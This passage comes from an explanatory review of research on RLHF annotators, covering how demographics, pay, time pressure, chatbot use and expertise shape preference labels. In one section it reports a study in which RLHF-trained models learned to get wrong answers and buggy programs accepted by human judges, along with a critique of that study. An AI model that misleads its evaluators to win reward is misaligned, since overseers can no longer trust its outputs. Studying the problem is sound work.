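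In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave everyone who saw a given prompt the same four answers to choose from. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, for a total of about 300,000 choices. For most prompts, the researchers prepared answers that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. One dimension contrasts secular with traditional values, and the other contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security.

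People within each country varied widely, but these dimensions did not account for significant variation between countries. The same dimensions do separate countries in general surveys of values, so national differences in attitudes to religion or authority may have little to do with which travel tips people like. The result does not cover openly political or religious prompts, where national differences may well be larger.

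*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found little difference between demographic groups. Ten annotators judged each scenario and picked the preferable action, giving about 23,000 judgements in total. All the recorded groups chose actions that expressed a given trait at similar rates. These rates are averages over many scenarios, so the groups could still have disagreed on particular scenarios in ways that cancelled out.

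### How a real difference can predict so little

A statistically significant difference between two groups means that their averages probably differ, but it gives little information about how much their members overlap. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger annotators each choose between a formal answer and a chatty one. The formal answer wins 55% of the older group's votes and 45% of the younger group's. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Yet someone who guessed "formal" for every older annotator and "chatty" for every younger one would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Age explains 1% of the variation in the choices.

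Now suppose that half of the older annotators choose formal answers 85% of the time and the other half 25%, while half of the younger annotators choose them 75% of the time and the other half 15%. The group averages are still 55% and 45%. Someone who knew from earlier labels which way each person leaned could predict 80% of choices correctly. Knowing each person's age as well would not improve the predictions.

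Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found a similar pattern in real data. They combined five datasets of ratings, covering offensiveness and politeness (both from POPQUORN), intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Together these held 147,648 annotations by 2,614 people in the United States. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions were given only the text. Others were also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that let the model learn that person's habits from their other ratings.

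Demographics improved predictions a little for annotators whose other ratings had been in the training data. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the initial improvement came mainly from people with a combination of traits that no one else in the test data shared, so the description identified them individually. For people with common combinations, demographics gave no consistent gain.

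Orlikowski and colleagues think there may be few demographic patterns for the model to learn, though it may also have been bad at learning them. They cite an analysis by Hu and Collier of several datasets, three of them among the five, in which annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. However, Fleisig and colleagues had earlier found that demographics improved predictions while identification numbers made them worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites work in which the difficulty of a text and the sensitivity of the annotator explained more than demographics did.

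The advantage of knowing the individual may be smaller for preference labels. All five tasks asked for ratings on a scale, so an identification number could help by revealing who tends to give high scores, a habit that doesn't matter when people compare two answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about preferences. It brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had been tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned each participant's own preferences. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points out of 100 above an untuned one, and the personal model only 1.5 points above the pooled one, so most of the benefit apparently came from tastes the participants shared.

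A fuller profile did not make individual choices easy to predict either. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and personal statement of values, then showed it that person's four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The favourite implied by participants' ratings matched their stated first choice 69% of the time, and this inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be in practice.

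*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests how well language models can predict a person's judgements from a few of that person's earlier ones. With eight examples, the models were right about 50% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. With examples from other people instead, they were right 46% and 48% of the time. The paper also reports that individuals matched the majority label of three annotators 80% and 77% of the time, but these figures overstate agreement because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Three people choosing at random among three labels would match it 71% of the time in cases where a majority existed.

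Personal habits seem much easier to detect from many labels than from one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their decisions. A classifier correctly identified which of the four had written a single label and explanation 57% of the time, and was right 96% of the time when given the average of fifty. Writing style helped the classifier, and four people are a tiny sample.

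### Group averages and small pools

Group differences can do harm even when background predicts a person's labels poorly, because training can amplify a small lean in the pooled labels. Under the idealised assumptions of the earlier cheerful-openings example, with β at 0.1, an entirely older pool would multiply the odds of a formal answer by about seven and an entirely younger pool would divide them by about seven, even though age explains only 1% of the variation between choices.

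Individual differences matter more when the pool is small. If a developer hired pools of twenty older annotators from the example, each pool's average preference would typically differ from 55% by about seven points, not far short of the ten-point gap between the generations. With 1,000 annotators per pool, the typical difference would be about one point. In a pool like Anthropic's early one, where about twenty people supplied most of the data, the particular people recruited may have mattered as much as their demographics.

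Kirk and colleagues simulated a related choice with PRISM's American sample. They let small groups of participants select the model they rated highest, then checked how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 White participants tended to choose models that were better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not White.

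### Facts, tastes and harms

On questions of fact, a difference between groups usually means that some people made more mistakes. In POPQUORN's reading task, annotators with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school. Part of this gap may reflect how much people highlighted rather than how well they understood, because the score measured how closely the highlighted words matched a reference answer, and annotators often found the right answer but highlighted too much. Combining several people's answers helps with questions of fact, but not with matters of taste.

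Age is the most consistent influence on taste in these studies. It affected politeness ratings and, more than ethnicity or politics, the choice between chatbots. Annotators with degrees also rated the same emails less polite than those without did, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that social status affects how people read a message. If this difference carries over to comparisons, a developer that replaces general annotators with professionals might change how polite the model is as well as how accurate.

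Background seems to matter most when an item concerns the annotator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research that found the strongest effects for such items, for example when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic content. They also cite a study that selected texts about race and anti-Blackness and found that annotators' race affected their offensiveness ratings. POPQUORN used general Reddit comments, which would dilute any such effect.

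Background has even less effect on ratings of ordinary chatbot conversations. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which model was better overall. Most of the conversations were requests for information about subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and few gave the models a chance to behave unethically. An average over everyday prompts can therefore show almost no effect of background even if a few hundred prompts about abortion or policing divide annotators sharply. A developer that wants to know whether its annotator pool is lopsided would need to examine those prompts separately.

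### Research volunteers and production annotators

Most people in these studies volunteered through a research platform or survey company and gave their own opinions. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer, whereas developers' annotators often work under written rules. Selecting annotators for agreement with staff, as OpenAI and Meta did, could also remove many people whose background would have led them to choose differently. The gaps in a production pool may therefore be smaller than in a representative sample, though they could be larger on matters the rules leave open if screening favours one kind of person.

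Zhang and colleagues came closer to production conditions with a second dataset, Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The annotators received training and took attention tests, and people checked their written reasons for their choices. At least ten annotators judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can compare groups of paid workers directly. However, the annotators chose the answers they personally preferred rather than applying a company's policy.

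None of these designs can show that background itself causes differences in labels. Researchers cannot randomly assign people an age or a nationality, and groups also differ in English fluency, experience with chatbots and how carefully they answer. Researchers have to train models on different groups' labels to find out whether a difference in labels would change a model.

Some differences between annotators don't show up in their labels, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. If every answer is secular, a devout annotator and an atheist may well pick the same one. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised these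 figures to 60% and 53%.

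## Experiments on pay, time pressure and attention

Two people with the same background may label differently if one is paid by the hour and the other by the piece. Researchers can separate the effect of work terms from differences between the people who accept them by assigning the terms at random. They have run such experiments on other kinds of online work since at least 2009. No known experiment has varied pay, piece rates, bonuses or deadlines for preference labels, so estimates of how pay affects a chatbot have to rely on evidence from other tasks.

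### Higher pay and bonuses

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on MTurk, the site where Anthropic later found many of its annotators. Workers who earned more per task did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers on a lower rate. Workers paid only for meeting a quota did better work than workers on a piece rate, and earned less.

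*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which bonuses had no effect and two others in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels.

Beck and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 2,784 people in the United States checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures and included errors. Everyone earned £1.95, and half could win another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate tenth. The bonus did not make them more accurate, but it was a weak incentive, worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or about 4% of the fee.

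The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules won't find that kind of error by looking longer. The same probably applies to a general annotator judging a medical answer.

A small change in workload had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, including fewer of those that really were wrong. Annotation software that asks for a written reason after some choices but not others might shift preference labels in the same way.

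In the closest study of preference labels, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) offered everyone the same pay. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base fee. For 45 people the checks looked like any other pair, and for the other 45 they included an instruction to select a particular answer.

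With disguised checks, people who passed got 92% of the remaining pairs right, compared with 81% for those who failed. With visible instructions, the figures were 90% and 83%. Disguised checks may be better at finding careless annotators, although with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Since everyone could earn the same bonus, the experiment does not show whether the money made anyone more careful.

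### Annotators who contradict themselves

Scoring the same thing differently on two occasions may be a sign of careless work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such inconsistency in two datasets. One was PRISM, the collection of ratings of live chatbot answers. The other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

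In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases, all greetings, pleasantries or simple facts, reflected no real preference. They attributed another 14 to judgements people formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the cases cannot show how common the problem is.

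The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. That figure may include pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt, and scoring those differently expresses a preference, which is what the ratings are meant to record. PRISM participants rated enough answers to opening prompts to produce as many as 54,000 such pairs. One of the paper's robustness checks covers about 44,000 pairs and finds nearly the same rate, 55%.

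Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 17% of these comparisons, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The first version mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output. Participants on average rated the first 15 points more harmful, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

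### What filtering removes

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. This analysis used another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

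inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio of 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A high ratio could also reflect fine distinctions between prompts rather than inconsistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. If a careful annotator rates five increasingly severe prompts on one theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, that spread may be as wide as the spread of the annotator's ratings overall. The ratio would then be about 1, the same as for someone who clicks at random. An annotator who rates all five at 90 would get a ratio of 0.

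The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13-point gap is between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by half as much, or 6.6 points.

To compare verdicts, Li and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and used a cut-off of 50 to decide whether the majority considered a prompt harmful. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure is apparently the sum of the two. Even 11% may be high for ordinary training data, because they favoured borderline prompts, on which a majority is easily overturned. Dropping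 half of the annotators at random would probably change some verdicts too.

It is harder to tell whether the filter removes random error or people who judge prompts differently. People with higher ratios rated prompts as less harmful on average (a correlation of −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues read as evidence that inconsistency is not just random error. But random clicking would also lower the average on prompts that most people rate above 50, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether these people were careless or lenient. Showing people the same prompts again later would help distinguish the two, because a lenient but careful person would give the same low score twice.

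The filter may remove a particular kind of person, but not a particular demographic group. Age, race, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators rated prompts as somewhat less harmful, and that people with more experience of online abuse rated them as more harmful. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

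A developer could therefore filter out many of its more permissive annotators without visibly changing the pool's demographics. This would suit a company with a strict policy of its own, but not one that wants evidence about public opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Ratings and choices

Even attentive people may give different labels when the form of the question changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge 720 items from Anthropic's published preference data, each a conversation with two possible answers. In one task they graded single answers from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both answers and chose the better one, or neither. Everyone did both tasks on the same items at different times.

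The choice implied by an annotator's two grades for an item matched the same person's direct choice 60% of the time. Two different annotators who both chose directly agreed 59% of the time, so changing the task altered the label about as often as changing the annotator did. But most of the mismatches involved a tie. People reversed their own choice in 12% of cases, while two annotators chose opposite answers in 19%.

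Some of the mismatch may not be due to the format. No annotator did the same task twice, so the study can't measure how often they would have contradicted themselves within the same format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that paired choices are more reliable than grades, although that expectation is partly why developers mostly use them. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices implied by grades. There was also little overlap between the items that divided annotators most in each task. A developer that discards disputed items would therefore keep a different dataset depending on how it asked the question, even with the same annotators judging the same answers.

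### Beliefs about the model

Annotators may also consider what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Participants chose between pairs of videos in which the car drove legally along the same route, once quickly and once more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither.

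People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). This makes sense if they were thinking about what the car might do next, since a fast route close to other traffic is a poor choice for an unreliable driver. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included only the 146 of 259 participants who passed the quality checks, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

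Nobody in this experiment judged text, so the size of any similar effect on chatbot labels is unknown. But annotators need some idea of a chatbot's abilities. Someone who believes the model can search the web has a reason to trust its links, and Anthropic tried to correct that belief by warning its workers about invented web addresses.

The speed of an answer may also affect how people rate it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how long people waited for a chatbot's answer to begin. People who waited two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than did people who waited nine or twenty seconds, and less useful than did people who waited nine. The designers of compar:IA, a French site where the public compares chatbots, expected slow answers to do worse. Annotators who watch answers arrive might therefore favour a model for its speed or slowness, and the reward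 model would be trained as if they had preferred its text.

### Annotators who use chatbots

A worker who wants to save time can also hand the task to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the MTurk workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30% when workers received no instructions about using language models. It fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use them and made it harder, such as by disabling copy and paste.

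These estimates date from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, and the share may have changed a great deal since. They also concern writing tasks. Choosing between two answers produces no text for a classifier to examine, so estimating the share for preference labels would have to rely on keystrokes, timing or workers' own reports.

If an annotator pastes in a chatbot's text as an example answer, an outsider might later mistake the chatbot's vocabulary for the annotator's own English. If the annotator instead asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, only the chatbot's preference enters the data. The annotator could overrule that preference, but may not. In the emissions experiment, participants who viewed AI more favourably let through more of the errors attributed to it.

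### From piece rates to longer answers

Paying annotators a piece rate could affect a chatbot's prose because they earn more by working faster. At 50 cents a comparison, someone who spends three minutes on each makes $10 an hour, and someone who spends one minute makes $30. The faster annotator has to skim, and can see how long an answer is, whether it has headings and bullet points, and how confident it sounds, but needs more time to find out whether it is correct. If annotators choose answers by these visible features, the reward model will learn to score answers the same way.

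Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes in a difficult real-world task, and found that financial incentives could make work faster but lower its quality. The pace of Anthropic's MTurk workers fits this pattern, though they had chosen piece work themselves.

The link between speed and worse labels is less certain. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people took and their accuracy. Slower participants were more accurate after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, but participants set their own pace, and conscientious people may take longer. They also cite work by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that hurried annotators may judge by superficial features, and advise developers to review unusually fast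 labels, but they did not test the effect of time pressure.

The idea that skimming makes annotators favour length, formatting or a confident tone seems to rest on argument alone. This link also matters most, because the effect of careless labels depends on which answers they favour. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of how to monitor and reward annotators, treats each careless label as a coin toss. Random labels like these weaken a preference but never reverse it. If careful annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and 30% of all labels are random, the better answer still wins 71% of the time.

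Suppose that those 30% come from skimmers who choose the longer answer 70% of the time, while careful annotators choose it half the time. The longer answer then wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 56% of comparisons. Under the same idealised assumptions as in the cheerful-openings example, with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a long answer by about eleven, whereas random carelessness would leave them unchanged.

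If a developer's labels favor longer answers, annotators may have skimmed, or they may have read carefully and preferred longer answers because these often contain more useful information. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to piece rates or hourly pay and give both groups pairs of answers in which the longer one adds only padding.

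## Expert and non-expert annotators compared

Extra time and effort help annotators only if they can recognise a mistake. Since 2023, researchers have studied this by having people with different levels of knowledge judge the same answers. They have applied the word "expert" loosely to graduates of any subject, themselves, computer science students and practising psychiatrists.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

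In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways, varying the length and adding deliberate errors of fact or language. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The judges were 377 MTurk workers in the United States and 20 "experts". The experts saw a sample of 200 pairs of answers. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily special knowledge of the topics.

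Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. An answer rated D points above another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the comparisons between them, counting each tie as half a win. The last column below applies this formula to correct answers of about 50 words and answers of about 100 words with roughly three major errors.

| Judges | Short, correct | Long, major errors | Implied share for the wrong answer |
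|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk workers | 970 | 1025 | 58% |
| Graduates | 1029 | 892 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 1096 | 861 | 21% |
| Claude 1 | 1052 | 979 | 40% |

Length does not fully explain the gap. Against a correct answer of the same length, the long wrong answer would win 41% of the time with MTurk workers and 17% with graduates. The workers' caring less about accuracy would not fully explain it either, because when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, workers rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally, while graduates clearly distinguished them. The graduates may have been more careful rather than more knowledgeable, since they spent about two minutes on each pair and the workers were required to spend only 20 seconds. The graduates' ratings are also imprecise, because some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

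Annotators can also miss errors when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer in different tones, then had Prolific workers mark each answer for factual and other errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves and called these judgements "expert". Workers reported factual errors 4.3% of the time in answers written in the models' normal tone, while the researchers reported them 20.3% of the time. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for very assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones.

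Individual workers probably noticed more errors than these gaps suggest. Hosking and colleagues combined workers' marks by majority, so an error that only one of four people spotted would not be counted. The workers earned 60 pence per pair of answers, typically over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style themselves, and they were testing their own hypothesis.

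In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers from Upwork had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

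Readers accepted 65% of the models' wrong answers after the models were trained with a reward model built for the reading task, up from 41% before. With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs that were accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The models' accuracy barely changed. The study shows how knowledgeable people fail under time pressure, but it does not measure how much expertise helps, because Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability.

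In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later described serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the reward model received no story. When the critics corrected these faults and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more of the wrong answers that Wen's trained models wrote, but it is doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have produced such answers.

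### How missing knowledge becomes a bias

A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme case of judging without being able to check the answer, because it can reward only how plausible an argument sounds. Hosking and colleagues suggest that when checking takes effort, people similarly rely on surface features such as fluency instead of verifying facts.

Suppose that an annotator compares a correct answer in a plain tone with a wrong one in a confident tone. The annotator detects the error with probability d and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the annotator picks the confident answer with probability c:

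P(wrong answer chosen) = (1 − d) × c

If c is 0.7, a specialist who detects 80% of such errors chooses the wrong answer 14% of the time, and a general annotator who detects 20% chooses it 56% of the time. At β = 0.1, under the idealised assumptions of the earlier examples, training on the general annotator's labels would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by about eleven. Adding more labels of the same kind would only make the reward model fit this wrong preference more closely. Annotators who can't tell which answer is right produce this bias only if they tend to rely on the same cue, because random guesses would not favour either answer.

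Experts may also reward a confident tone. When both answers are correct, there is no error to detect, and a specialist who likes that tone will choose the more confident one. A developer could therefore buy expert labels and get a model that is more accurate but also more confident, including when it is wrong.

Clinicians also seem to be influenced by style. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians asked their own questions and compared models' answers. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had no clear effect after the analysis controlled for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, but bold text and lists still had an effect. Adjusting for style changed the ranking of models only slightly.

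Trained writers also seem to rely on stylistic cues. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert judges preferred human writing to text from a prompted model 83% of the time, compared with 44% for lay readers. After the researchers fine-tuned models on individual authors' books, experts preferred the human version only 38% of the time and lay readers 31%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had helped experts recognise machine text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a companion study, found that after fine-tuning, general readers still favoured the AI text by a wider margin than trained writers did. Judgements of prose quality can't be checked against a correct answer, so these results show a difference in taste rather than in the ability to find errors.

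### How far experts agree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.08 between Wu and Aji's MTurk workers and graduates. Specialists can agree much more when they mark answers as right or wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on 84% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with a value of 0.21 on a similar measure.

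Agreement also falls when the judgement involves applying knowledge to a case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for individual physicians on whether an answer matched the relevant evidence, and 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it applied that evidence well. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians agreed moderately about which answers were safer, but had low confidence in 96% of their judgements about how well an answer justified its advice. If an annotation form forced a choice, the labels from such uncertain judgements would look the same as those from confident ones.

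The largest dataset comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

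Physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, which means that few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, though they may still have reasoned differently. Most cases had two judges, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate carelessness from real differences of opinion about a particular case. Both fall within the 82% of variation left unexplained. They also found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, and the test was too weak to rule out an effect.

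Disagreement is sharper in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight aspects of safety and quality. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. It was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could matter most. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

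Some of this disagreement might disappear in preference labels, where a rater's overall harshness doesn't matter, but the differences in philosophy would remain. A larger panel would measure the average view more precisely, but a model trained on that average might follow a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would recommend. Three people are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

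Seniority may matter too. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) found that less and more experienced psychiatrists preferred different answers. The researchers suggest that the generations may differ in how they like to communicate with patients. A developer that hires mainly junior doctors, perhaps because they are cheaper or have more flexible hours, could therefore train a chatbot that talks to patients differently from one trained on senior doctors' preferences.

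High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they could easily miss the same bugs. Shared training can have a similar effect. One of the three experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had trained with another, so some of their agreement may reflect a common school of thought.

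### Experts and AI judges

In HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared models with physicians on five sets of clinical cases, but no untuned model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five. On one set, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On another, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time. The models also disagreed with one another when they scored the same answers by the same criteria.

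A model can give the answer most experts favor without reflecting how divided they are. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians judged cases that involved conflicting values, and their typical level of disagreement was equivalent to a 72–28 split between two options. A typical model gave the same response at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases, and its answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. AI feedback from one such model would make a contested question look nearly unanimous.

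Telling a model to act as a particular expert does not solve this. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models different expert personas and had them annotate. Labels from the same model with different personas agreed with kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models with the same persona agreed with kappas of 0.48 to 0.64. The choice of model therefore affected the labels more than the choice of persona. Simulated debates that started from the real experts' labels reached the experts' consensus only about half the time.

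Evidence from law is more limited. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that replacing one AI judge's labels with another's preserved the direction of 92% of preference pairs and reversed only 1%. The dataset is therefore stable when the AI judge changes, but lawyers might still disagree with all the judges.

### Training on specialists' labels

Better labels should produce a better reward model, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this. Nvidia collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Those who judged science and mathematics (STEM) answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each group's labels and tested them on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

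| Labels used in training | Number of comparisons | Code, RM-Bench | Code, JudgeBench | Better-looking wrong answers, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

The last column covers pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. The reward model trained on engineers' labels scored little better than chance on these, but had the highest score, 94%, when the correct answer looked better. It also did worst on JudgeBench's coding problems. However, those scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the category probably has only 42 problems, and the gap between engineers and general annotators is two problems.

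Wang and colleagues attribute the weak coding results to their instructions. They told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks test only correctness. The engineers may have judged real-world code well and still produced labels that trained the reward model to favor code that looks good. The model trained on STEM labels did better on code, but not on mathematics, where it scored 75% on JudgeBench compared with 82% for the model trained on general labels. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of expertise, because each group judged different prompts and the datasets differ in size. In a proper test, specialists and general annotators would label the same pairs, and researchers would train one model on each set of labels.

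The specialists' reported agreement, a kappa of about 0.89, also overstates how much they agreed. Nvidia had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three closest labels and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely. If four engineers judge a program and only one notices a bug, that engineer's label is the most likely to be discarded.

### One expert's criteria, many answers

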